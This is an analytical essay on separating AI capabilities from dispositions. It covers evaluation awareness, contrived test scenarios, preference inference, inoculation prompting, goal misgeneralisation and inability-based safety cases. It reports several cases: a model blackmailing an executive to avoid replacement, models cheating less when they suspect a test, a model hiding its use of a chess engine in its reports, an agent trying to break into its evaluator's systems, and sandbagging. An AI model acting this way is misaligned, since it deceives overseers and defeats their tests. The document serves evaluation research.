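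The model used manipulative techniques when instructed to, and it changed what people believed and did. But a higher rate of manipulative replies did not consistently predict a larger effect. Results also differed by topic and country, and the model was least effective on health.

A test that recorded only whether people changed their minds would miss a model that constantly tries to manipulate people but does it badly. Such a model could become dangerous if its skill improved. If a test recorded only attempts, a clumsy model might look worse than one that rarely tries but always succeeds.

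The count of manipulation attempts still depends on the model's ability, because a person, or more often another model, has to recognise each technique in the text. Crude flattery is easy to spot, but a skilled manipulator might present true facts in a misleading order, which the rater could miss entirely. Beyond some level of skill, the measured propensity to manipulate could fall as the real one rises. Evaluators can look for this by checking whether people's beliefs move towards falsehoods in conversations where no techniques were counted.

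When a model manipulates someone after being told to, the result mainly shows that it will comply and knows how, so it is limited evidence of the model's inclination to manipulate. How often the model manipulates when told only to persuade is better evidence of what it would do in an ordinary sales or campaign job.

### When a model recognises the test

A model's ability to recognise a test can change which inclination an evaluator sees. Needham, Edkins and colleagues tested this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing.

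In a scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 managed a company's email and found that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. The researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This does not prove that the conclusion caused the difference, since the runs where the model suspected a test may have differed in other ways, or it may have decided to act harmlessly before calling the situation a test.

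An experiment gives better evidence if it directly changes the model's belief about whether it is being tested. In November 2026, peralice took a scenario in which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added a sentence to the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57% to 53%, which could easily be chance. This was a few days' work on one scenario, and the added sentence may have acted as a hint to behave well as well as telling the model that it was in a test. Testing a sentence that said the benchmark measured speed would help to separate these two effects.

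A model that gets better at recognising tests can improve its benchmark score while its behaviour in use stays the same. Suppose a model cheats in 34% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 7% when it does. If it recognises half of a benchmark's scenarios as tests, it will cheat in 20.5% of runs. A later version that recognises 90% of them will cheat in 9.7%, and a reader might conclude that training had halved its inclination to cheat. With real users, who give it no reason to suspect a test, both versions would still cheat 34% of the time.

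Developers often publish how frequently a model recognises tests but not how this affects its behaviour. cheema (2026) makes this complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic reported signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the system card gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. Readers need evidence of invariance, meaning that the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, because recognising tests would cause no problem for the evaluator if it didn't change the model's behaviour.

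Some attempts to avoid recognition could themselves affect a score. Sehwag and colleagues' dangerous tools had names such as "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access", which few real companies would use. They interpret the higher rates with harmless names as a sign that models rely on alarming words instead of thinking about consequences. The harmless names may also have made the scenarios look less like tests. Both explanations predict the same increase, and the experiment can't separate them. (Their category of pressure called "evaluation awareness" does not help, because those messages tell the model that hardly anyone is checking its actions, not that it is in a test.)

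### Whether contrived scenarios produce the behaviour they report

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection in *Lessons from a Chimp*, comparing research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. One of the apes, Nim Chimpsky, learned signs and at first seemed to form short sentences with them, but he never acquired a grammar. When Herbert Terrace, who led the Nim project, studied the recordings, he found that much of this apparent language was Nim copying signs his teachers had just made.

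Summerfield and colleagues criticize some AI researchers for relying on striking single transcripts, leaving out control conditions and describing outputs in words that presuppose intentions. Researchers may also write a scenario in which a model is given a goal, told that nothing else matters and left with only a harmful way to achieve it. If the model acts harmfully, it may be continuing the story in the obvious way.

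Researchers told GPT-6 Astra that they were testing its ability to play chess and left a chess engine within its reach. Hoang (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, and Astra used the engine in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, Astra used the engine in none of five games. That result would have had about a 3% chance if Astra had still been using the engine half the time. Much of the apparent cheating therefore depended on an ambiguous phrase. Astra also didn't mention the engine in its final reports, which is harder to excuse because a user would want to know about it under either reading of the phrase.

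One reply is that a stress test is meant to use extreme conditions. Sehwag and colleagues argue that their messages represent pressures found in ordinary work and, unlike a jailbreak, do not adapt to the model's replies. This is convincing for a tight deadline, but less so for the highest levels of pressure, where the company may be about to collapse and senior executives are writing to the agent.

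A better reply is that models also misbehave when no one has designed a scenario to make them. AISI, where several of Summerfield's co-authors worked, reviewed its tests of hacking ability in 2026. It had not prompted any model to cheat, yet every model it examined sometimes tried to. When a configuration mistake made one task impossible, the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. As in PropensityBench, the legitimate route was closed, but this time by accident, as also happens in ordinary software.

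Evidence from everyday use is plentiful but less reliable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. Overeagerness is the largest category, with 43% of the reports, and only 6% involve cheating to obtain a reward. About 41% describe no real damage, and 3% describe severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, a language model sorted them, and nobody has counted the uses that went well. The reports therefore show that people report similar behaviour outside laboratories, but not how often it happens.

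Summerfield and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to percentages. PropensityBench's average of 46.9% describes 979 scenarios that its researchers chose, and no one knows how often real work resembles them. A contrived scenario can still show that a model will do something under stated conditions, provided the instructions are clear and a control run rules out simpler explanations. To estimate how often the model does it in ordinary use, evaluators need a sample of that use.

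### Checklist for reading a published propensity score

1. **What does the percentage count?** A failure "at any point" in a long conversation gives a higher figure than a failure per decision. Check how many runs there were, because 0.8% may be a single one.
2. **Could the model have done it?** Look for a second run in which the evaluators told it to find the shortcut, or for evidence that it noticed the opportunity.
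3. **Was the bad option easier?** If so, some of the failures may come from weak models that could not manage the good one.
4. **Was there a matching control?** It should have the same length and number of messages, without the pressure or temptation.
5. **Were the rules clear?** If one added definition removes the behaviour, the original prompt was probably ambiguous.
6. **Who detected the behaviour?** A low rate means little if the method misses well-hidden cases.
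7. **Does the behaviour change when the model thinks it is in a test?** A figure for how often it recognises tests does not answer this.
8. **Do other tests of the same trait rank the models similarly?** If not, the score applies only to the behaviour in that test.

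## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Every test so far relies on an assumption, either about what a model's output is aimed at or about which features of a situation count as incentives. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of observed behaviour can supply such an assumption. Their paper is about machines that learn what a person wants by watching her, but the argument applies to anything whose competence is in doubt, including a language model.

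### Three explanations of a losing chess player

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R scores each action in each situation by how much the agent wants it. The planner p turns those scores into a policy π, which is a complete list of what the agent does in every situation:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

The planner contains all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. Roughly speaking, p is the agent's ability and R is its goal. (The match with "disposition" is loose, because a habit that serves no goal is a disposition too, and it belongs to the planner.)

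Suppose a chess player keeps reaching positions with two tempting moves. Move A gives checkmate, while move B takes a pawn but lets her opponent give checkmate. She plays B every time and loses.

| Planner | Reward | Why she plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: judges a move by what it captures | Wants to win | Taking the pawn looks like progress |
| Perfect | Wants to lose | B loses at once |
| Fixed habit: captures whenever possible | None: every result scores 0 | She would play B whatever she wanted |

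Watching more games can rule out one explanation of her play, but an observer can always revise the explanation to fit. If she later captures a piece and the capture happens to give checkmate, she can't be a perfect player who simply wants to lose. But she could be a perfect player who wants to lose most of her games and win a few to avoid suspicion. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy is enough. They assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, so further observation would not help.

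One rival explanation needs no repair at all. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

In the example, the weak player tries to win and a second player tries to lose by the same method, so the two make the same move in every position.

A coach who sees a player lose has to know whether the player is weak or losing on purpose. Lessons would help a weak player, but they would frustrate someone who was losing to encourage a child. Without assumptions about the player's rationality, the coach has no safe choice. Whatever the coach does, there is some reward function under which the result falls short of the best possible one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

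### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward does not reliably identify a player's goal, even if it rules out explanations that seem contrived, such as the player who loses on purpose and hides it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that generates the player's moves must contain enough information to generate them, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the moves alone. The habit explanation consists of that shortest program plus a short instruction to ignore the reward, so it is always close to the simplest explanation available, although it credits the player with no goal. The mirror-image player's program is only two minus signs longer than the original's.

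Suppose the shortest program for the moves takes 10,000 bits and the habit explanation takes 10,050. The standard way to favour simplicity halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit. If the sensible explanation, a weak player who wants to win, takes 10,300 bits, the habit explanation outweighs it by a factor of 2<sup>250</sup>. If the sensible explanation takes only 10,000 bits, it outweighs the habit explanation by a factor of 2<sup>50</sup>. But the mirror-image player might then need only four more bits than the sensible explanation, so an explanation that gets her goal exactly backwards would keep as much as a sixteenth of the sensible explanation's weight.

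Much therefore depends on how complicated the sensible explanation is, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer arguments and a conjecture about this rather than a proof. A sensible explanation has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and one person may judge the same choice differently on two occasions. The sensible explanation therefore seems to contain information that the behaviour does not. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the habit explanation runs about as fast as the policy itself.

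This is the weakest step, because a similar argument would count against simplicity in physics. Physicists explain events by combining initial conditions with laws, and someone could always propose a "law" that just lists everything that happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding the real laws. Similarly, the sensible explanation of a chess player may be long and still be the shortest one that accounts for her moves.

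The comparison with physics holds only if the agent contains something that works like a reward function. Physicists have good reason to think the world runs on fairly simple laws, but it is less clear that a person or a language model has a compact goal that much of its behaviour depends on. If a model does have one, a short program for its behaviour would probably have to include it, and simplicity would be a better guide than Armstrong and Mindermann suggest. Even then, the mirror-image explanation would remain a close rival.

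### Assumptions that identify a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what the agent is likely to want or get wrong. The observer can make an assumption about the planner and infer the reward, or the other way round.

A common assumption about the planner is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value. Suppose that move A is worth 1 and move B is worth −1 to a player who wants to win. She should then play A with probability

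$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + e^{-1}} \approx 0.88$$

A player who wants to lose should play A only 12% of the time, compared with 88% for a player who wants to win. Each B is therefore e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, times as likely from a player who wants to lose, and each A is less likely by the same factor. If the player chooses B nine times and A once, her moves are e<sup>16</sup>, or about nine million, times as likely if she wants to lose. An observer who assumes that mistakes are random will be almost certain that a weak player is losing on purpose. That assumption is unsafe for weak players because they make the same mistake over and over.

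When the assumption is true, an observer can learn a lot about an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves limits on how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, depending on how often the agent visits each situation. It also shows that if the observer knows only that the agent learns to do nearly as well as possible over time, the observer can work out the agent's preferred action in each situation, but in general nothing about how it ranks the alternatives.

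Researchers have also assumed a reward and inferred people's beliefs from their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work on professional tennis in which researchers gave the server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then inferred what players believed about how their serving strategy affected their chances. An ability test depends on the same kind of assumption when the assessor treats a model's output as an attempt at the right answer. That assumption is safe for professional players but would be a poor one for a model that had learned to score badly on certain tests.

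Even if we assume that an agent understands the consequences of its actions, its behaviour can fit several goals. Imagine a chess player who gets 5 private bonus points for capturing the queen and always loses them when the game ends. Her total is the same as it would be without the bonus, so she plays the same moves as someone who cares only about the result. An observer can't tell the two apart without further restrictions on what she might want.

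People judge one another's goals all the time, so they must share many assumptions of this kind. *Learning human preferences* gives examples: preferences change more slowly than beliefs, and a red face and shouting mean anger. If the chess player starts winning when someone offers her £1,000 a game, most observers will conclude that she could have won before. They assume that she wants the money, and that the offer made winning more attractive without making it easier. The demand and incentive account needs the same assumptions, but they are much less secure for a language model, because nobody knows in advance what works as a prize.

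### Belief, desire and blocked attempts

Philosophers described this problem long before anyone wanted to infer goals by computer. Donald Davidson, building on Frank Ramsey, held that a choice generally depends on how much someone values the possible consequences and how strongly she believes they will follow. An observer sees only the choice. When a chess player moves her queen, the observer can't tell from the move alone whether she believes it wins and wants to win, or believes it loses and wants to lose.

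Davidson's solution was to attribute beliefs and desires together, in a way that makes the person largely coherent and rational. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes his claim that nobody can attribute beliefs correctly without norms of coherence and rationality. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, these norms are assumptions about the planner.

An observer using Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" predicts what something will do by assuming it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have, then working out what would be rational. The beliefs depend on what it can perceive and what it needs to know, and the desires depend on its biological needs. This works well for animals that need food, but it is much less obvious what desires a language model ought to have.

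Abilities raise a related difficulty when something interferes with their use. Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* compares two well-known cases. In J. L. Austin's, a good golfer hits a putt and a gust of wind carries the ball away. He tried and failed, but he can still putt, just as a glass in bubble wrap is still fragile. In Keith Lehrer's, a person with a phobia of red sweets can't try to take one. This is closer to an electrical wire that is dead now but would become live, and so conduct, as soon as anything touched it.

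Both kinds of case occur in language models. The useless weather tool was like the gust of wind, because Flash-Lite kept its knowledge but failed to show it. Fine-tuning can be like touching the wire, because the training that gets a model to attempt a task may also teach it how. The model then succeeds at a task it could not do before.

Michael Fara treats an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries, and argues that nothing can have a disposition to respond to conditions it can't be in. A rubber ball nailed to a wall can't fall, so he says it has no disposition to bounce when dropped. By the same reasoning, someone who can't try to touch a spider lacks the ability to touch one. Vetter and Jaster report Randolph Clarke's objection that salt sealed in an unbreakable container would then no longer be soluble.

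Kadri Vihvelin asks what an obstacle has done to the mechanism behind an ability, which is a more useful question for an assessor. A coma might destroy the mechanism by which a patient raises her arm, or it might leave the mechanism intact and stop her from trying. In the second case, Vihvelin thinks we can truly call the patient able or unable, depending on the context. Vetter and Jaster doubt that this solves the problem. They imagine a patient whose mechanism for adding 279 and 315 is intact, but whose coma prevents every thought that could start it. They think there is a good sense in which she can't do the sum, because having an ability includes being able to start.

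Someone with a copy of a model's parameters can activate an intact but inactive mechanism by fine-tuning the model, so the presence of such a mechanism matters a great deal to anyone worried about theft. It matters less to a customer who can only type requests. A model with the mechanism and one without it may respond identically to every prompt, so an assessor has to examine the model's internals to tell them apart.

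### Evidence from inside the model

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a case where internal evidence would seem to settle the matter. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the last two tens, but he is playing as though he does. Alice calls, which ends the hand. If she wants the money, she must be judging from the cards that she will probably win, but if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she must be judging from his confidence that he has the tens.

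Alice's decision is the same either way, but the program behind it would differ. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who could read the program would know what Alice wanted, if its variables meant what their names suggested.

*Learning human preferences* distinguishes black-box knowledge of an agent (what it does), white-box knowledge (its algorithm) and structured white-box knowledge (its algorithm with correct labels on the parts). A trained network comes without such labels, and the same algorithm can take several sets of them. For example, someone could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences", or draw the boundary of the "action selector" so widely that it includes almost everything, as the habit explanation does.

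Experiments can rule out many of these labels. A researcher could change Alice's cards, then Bob's manner, and see which change affects the number in her program. If only the cards affect it, the number is an estimate based on the cards. It is harder to tell whether a high number means that she expects to win or to lose. A number that is high when Alice has good cards could be a belief that she will win. It could also be a wildly mistaken belief that she will lose, in which case calling when the number is high would mean that she wants to lose. We reject the second reading because we assume that beliefs mostly fit the facts, which is reasonable but isn't something we can find in the program.

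Probes and steering can also leave open whether a model is unable or unwilling to do a task. Suppose a language model keeps losing at chess, yet a simple probe can read the best move from its internal activity in 95% of positions. This rules out the explanation that the model never works out anything about the best move, but the model may still be unable to get this information into its reply, or something may be suppressing it. If researchers then find a direction in the model's activity and pushing along it makes the model play the best move, the improvement is consistent with calling that direction either "willingness to win" or "access to knowledge".

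In practice, researchers name the direction according to how they found it. They will probably call it willingness if they compared prompts that told the model to win with prompts that told it to lose, and knowledge if they compared positions the model solves with positions it doesn't. In both cases, they used the distinction between willingness and knowledge to sort the examples before measuring anything.

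Researchers can test whether a direction in a chess-playing model is correctly labelled "willingness" or "knowledge" by seeing what else affects it. Activity along a willingness direction should change when the prompt makes winning more or less attractive, but barely change with the number of moves to checkmate. A knowledge direction should show the reverse. Neither label fits a direction that responds to both, much as the shared refusal direction responds both when a model doesn't know the answer and when policy forbids giving it.

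This reasoning is circular at first, but it can correct itself. Voudouris and colleagues compare AI measurement to early thermometry, when researchers had to discover which physical quantities reliably tracked heat. They began with little more than their sense of hot and cold, and later used thermometers to find where that sense was wrong. Labels for directions could improve in the same way if several independent methods of finding the directions agreed.

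### Learning a skill in one manner and using it in another

Researchers can also teach a model a skill and a manner of answering together, then test whether it keeps the skill when it stops answering that way. A training method called inoculation prompting works only if a skill that a model learns while misbehaving is still available when it behaves well. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on flawed examples, such as code that cheats its tests, and added an instruction that asked for the flaw. The instruction made the models learn less of the unwanted behaviour, and in four settings they kept most of the skill that the examples taught.

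A related experiment tested this assumption with gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers chose tasks at which they expected the models to start with little or no ability:

- chess puzzles from the website Lichess
- a lookup puzzle, in which the model finds the numbers for two symbols in one table, subtracts the smaller from the larger and looks up the colour for the result in another table (the instructions never mention the subtraction, and the tables change every time)
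- 1,429 questions about events in 2024, all of them too recent for Llama's training data and about half of them too recent for gpt-oss-120b's

They also chose three pairs of manners, each overlapping more with the skill than the last. Putting the answer in bold or plain type should have nothing to do with solving the problem. Sounding hesitant or confident changes the tone of the reply but adds no reasoning. Whether the model writes out its reasoning or gives only the answer changes how it solves the problem.

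Each model learned two tasks at once, in opposite manners. For example, one model learned to answer the lookup puzzle in bold and the news questions in plain type. The researchers then asked the model to do each task in the other manner. They scored the loss in performance from 0 (the model did equally well in both manners) to 1 (it could not do the task at all in the untrained manner).

Changing either the type or the tone barely lowered gpt-oss-120b's performance on the news questions, lowered it slightly on the lookup puzzle, and lowered it substantially on chess. The model's chess in the manner it had not practised improved or held steady for about 5,000 training steps, then began to get worse. When the model learned the news questions with written reasoning, the gap between its answers with reasoning and its answers without it grew steadily during training, even though these questions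 are easy and need no reasoning.

The drop in performance without reasoning is the easiest to explain. The model had come to rely on its written working as part of the skill, so the task was harder without it. The chess result is more surprising because bold type can't help anyone play chess, yet training seems to have tied the skill to it. The difficulty of chess may be the reason, though the chess answers were also longer than the others.

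The models often ignored the instruction to change how they answered, which makes the results harder to interpret. If a model solves 60% of puzzles in bold, would solve 20% in plain type, and follows the instruction to use plain type only half the time, it will score 40% when asked for plain type. It will then appear to have lost a third of its skill instead of two thirds. The researchers therefore dropped results once fewer than half of the replies followed the instruction. On chess, this left results from about 1,000 training steps for bold and plain type and almost none for reasoning.

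This disobedience is worrying because it suggests that the manner had become attached to the task and no longer depended on the prompt. A model trained this way on cheating might keep cheating at programming, whatever its instructions, and behave well elsewhere. But the tasks were small, and the researchers fine-tuned on examples instead of using reinforcement learning, which developers rely on for harder skills. They also note that inoculation prompting has worked well so far on realistic programming tasks. The experiment shows that a skill and an irrelevant manner can become entangled, but not how often this happens when commercial models are trained.

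Other methods also achieve a partial separation. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* describes attaching a small add-on that already has the unwanted trait, so that the rest of the model has less need to learn it. In tests covering nine setups and five model families, the method still partly suppressed the traits the researchers wanted to keep.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) studies how a student model can learn a teacher model's skills without picking up its preferences, such as a fondness for one animal. Naming the preference precisely in the training prompts gave one of the best compromises between keeping the skills and removing the preference, and vaguer prompts did worse. Rewording the prompts preserved almost all of the skill and did not require the researchers to know what the preference was, but it removed less of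 the preference.

### Three views of where the line comes from

If behaviour can't determine where the line between capability and disposition falls, and internal evidence can do so only with added assumptions, it is an open question whether the line exists.

One view is that the line between capability and disposition marks a real difference in causes. Voudouris and colleagues call capabilities and propensities "conceptually independent" and require each to have a causal basis, meaning that properties of the system and the situation together produce the behaviour. The best argument for this view is that different faults need different fixes. A new instruction reduced GPT-4o's flattery within hours, but no instruction would have taught it a fact it had never learned.

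Voudouris and colleagues define capability and disposition by features of the situation, namely its demands and incentives, and use a single symbol for everything inside the system. This is a problem because two kinds of outside cause could act through the same internal mechanisms, as pressure from a user and evidence from a textbook partly do.

Others see the line as a useful convention. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that people have a purpose when they treat something as having preferences, which may be to predict its behaviour or to find out what would satisfy it. The best description for one purpose need not be the best for the other. Similarly, a company deciding whether to publish a model's parameters should include among the model's abilities anything that a week of fine-tuning would bring out, while a school choosing a tutoring program should count only what its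 pupils will see.

This is persuasive about which question to ask, but the purpose doesn't determine the answer. Once the company has chosen its definition, whether the model can design a weapon after a week of fine-tuning is a matter of fact. Dennett himself did not think the intentional stance was arbitrary. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he writes that the patterns we describe in terms of belief and desire impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor". Someone who ignored those patterns would be astonished that an ordinary person could predict what people will do.

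The remaining view is that the line is a matter of degree. David Lewis, in an outline dated January 2001, proposed that someone is able to do something if the only obstacles to it would disappear if things were slightly different. By this standard, a model that refuses a request only until the user rewords it still has the ability, while a model whose refusal survives months of retraining does not. There is no obvious point between these cases where "will not" becomes "cannot". Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, adds that some masks only make a disposition less likely to show itself. Reliability is also a matter of degree, and Vetter and Jaster point out that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in record time even though he almost always fails when he tries.

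A single scale would not distinguish a model that avoids a task from one that lacks the knowledge to do it. Suppose two models each need 50 examples before they can solve chess puzzles, one because it had learned to avoid chess and the other because it had never learned how knights move. They would have the same place on the scale, but a lesson about knights would help only the second. Voudouris and colleagues hold that dispositional properties come in degrees and still divide them into families, so the obvious improvement is to use two scales, one for capability and one for willingness. A losing chess player could then be rated fairly weak and slightly reluctant. To measure her on both scales, an assessor would still have to assume which changes to her situation count as help and which count as encouragement.

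## Using the distinction in an argument about risk

Arguments about AI risk depend on claims about what a model can do and what it will do. Such claims usually leave out their conditions, and an argument can fail because the conditions change between a premise and the conclusion. An assessor can catch this in three steps:

1. Mark every "can", "cannot", "will" and "will not" in the argument, including those hidden in words such as "safe", "dangerous" and "incompetent".
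2. Restate each one as what would happen under named conditions: which system, with which tools and instructions, in whose hands and over how many tries.
3. Check whether the conclusion still follows.

Someone might argue, "This model can write malware but will not, so it is safe to publish its parameters." Here "will not" means that the public product, with its filters, refuses ordinary users. The argument fails because, as with the phishing emails, people who download the parameters can run the model without those filters. The argument would be much stronger if it concluded only that the company could sell access through its website, because customers there would use the same filtered product. The assessor can judge both arguments without deciding whether the refusals reflect a true inclination.

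### Whether any goal can go with any level of ability

Much of the worry about advanced AI starts from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. In terms of conditions, the thesis is that for almost every such pairing, someone could build a system that would succeed at a wide range of tasks and, when it had several options, would choose the one that served that goal. Because the thesis is about what is possible, one example of each pairing would be enough to prove it.

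A simple chess program shows that a system's inclination can change while its ability stays the same. The program scores each position and searches for moves that lead to high scores. If a programmer flips the sign of the score, the same search looks for ways to lose. Nobody can point to such a sign in a language model, and Shapira and colleagues found that sycophancy shares parameters with the ability to learn from reliable sources. Their finding is evidence that inclinations and abilities are hard to separate in models trained as today's are, but it doesn't show that no system could have one without the other. Bostrom's caveats allow for some dependence, since a very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal.

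The standard argument for existential risk from AI combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is possible and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon (2021) object to this use of the thesis because they think "intelligence" changes its meaning between the two premises. In their view, an AI that could escape all human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about what its goals should be. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goals a system has. They argue that if both premises use the same meaning, at least one is false. They still expect that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

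Müller and Cannon's objection depends on inferring that a system will give up a bad goal because it can reflect on its goals. A system can reflect on its goals if it would produce and weigh good arguments about them when its output was aimed at doing so. It will give up a bad goal if weighing those arguments would change how it acts. A gambler may be able to explain why he ought to stop and still place the next bet. Müller and Cannon could reply that general intelligence includes being moved by good reasons. But this defines an ability as partly a disposition, and the premise about control then needs new support, because a system that reasoned well about its goals and kept them anyway might escape control just as easily.

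So the orthogonality thesis survives, but it supports weaker conclusions than people sometimes draw from it. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a post introducing the paper, Cannon reconstructs the conclusion as the claim that a superintelligent AI might have a goal at odds with human existence. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this kind of possibility and then reasoning as if they had shown that hostile AI was likely. How likely it is depends on what training produces, and the mixed cases matter to that question. If the training that makes a model good at reading people also makes it eager to please them, developers can't choose the ability and the inclination independently.

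### A competent system with the wrong goal

Training can also produce a goal that nobody intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues describe systems that keep their capabilities in unfamiliar conditions but pursue the wrong goal. They trained an agent to run through the obstacle courses of a video game and collect a coin, which always stood at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually without the coin.

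An agent that misses the coin may simply be bad at unfamiliar courses. Suppose two invented agents each attempt 100 courses with the coin in a new place:

| | Reaches the end | Takes the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Agent G | 92 | 15 |
| Agent H | 8 | 6 |

Agent H needs to get better at the game. Agent G is already good at it, and more practice at jumping won't make it change course to get the coin.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the remedies differ, using the example of an agent that plans ahead. One part of the agent predicts what each action will lead to, and another scores the results. If the predictions are poor, improving them should help. If the scoring is biased, this standard improvement can make things worse because it helps the agent pursue the wrong result more effectively.

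It can still be difficult to tell whether a failure reflects capability or disposition. Agent G might never have learned to tell the coin from the background, since running to the end had always been enough. The assessor could test this by making the coin larger and brighter, which would make it easier to see without making it worth more. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to open boxes with keys, in a setting where boxes always outnumbered keys. When keys outnumbered boxes, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use. They may have valued the keys for their own sake or been unable to work out that they had enough.

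*CoinRun* (2023) formally defines goal misgeneralisation as occurring when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimise a different reward. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, an observer can invent a reward to fit any behaviour. Agent H, for example, acts perfectly under a reward for falling into the nearest pit. The assessor therefore has to measure capability separately, for instance by counting the obstacles an agent clears.

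The reward itself may also be at fault. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports a conjecture that goal misgeneralisation explains why InstructGPT, an early assistant, gave competent answers to questions about how to commit crimes. But if the people rating its replies had rewarded such answers, the model would have learned what they taught it, and new training examples would not help until the ratings changed.

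To make an argument about risk, an assessor only has to show that a system would be effective at something harmful under new conditions, and that more ability would make it more effective. For the key collectors, the assessor would have to find out whether better arithmetic stops the collecting or speeds it up.

### Inferring "cannot" from failed tests

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) sorted such arguments by their main reason for expecting no catastrophe. An inability argument relies on the system being too weak to cause one, a control argument on the safeguards around the system, and a trustworthiness argument on the system behaving well although it could do harm. They also considered arguments that rely on the judgement of other AI systems that had proved credible.

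In an inability argument, "cannot" should mean that the system would fail at every route to catastrophe under any conditions it will meet in use. The evidence is that the system failed under conditions the evaluators chose. Suppose a model tries 100 times to break into a well-defended network and fails every time. A model with a 3% chance of success on each try would fail all 100 about 5% of the time, because 0.97<sup>100</sup> is about 0.05. The evaluators therefore can't confidently rule out a success rate just under 3%. At that rate, another 100 tries would be about 95% likely to include at least one success. If a single break-in could be catastrophic, these tests don't come close to showing that the model cannot cause a catastrophe.

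More tries would narrow the gap only if the model was trying to do the task. If it was sandbagging or quietly giving up, the tests measured its unwillingness rather than its inability. This distinction matters to a company when the conditions of use change, as they do in practice. A model that lacks the necessary knowledge will still lack it when a new user gives it a new prompt, but a model that was holding back may then do the task. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, one correct demonstration was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance.

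An inability argument is more convincing when it names the tasks the model would fail at. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), about Claude Opus 4, does this, drawing on evidence about both capabilities and propensities. It finds strong reassurance about routes to harm that would require the model to do long, highly reliable work without being detected, and less about other routes. A reader can then ask whether a particular harm requires that kind of work or only one bad action at the right moment.

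### What METR's agreement with Anthropic assumes

A judgement published in October 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how heavily an argument about risk can depend on what a model is unable to do. The judgement was about Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as they stood on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. One part of the report assesses whether a misaligned model might use its access to an organisation's systems to do serious harm, for example by altering the results of safety research.

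Anthropic judged this risk low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

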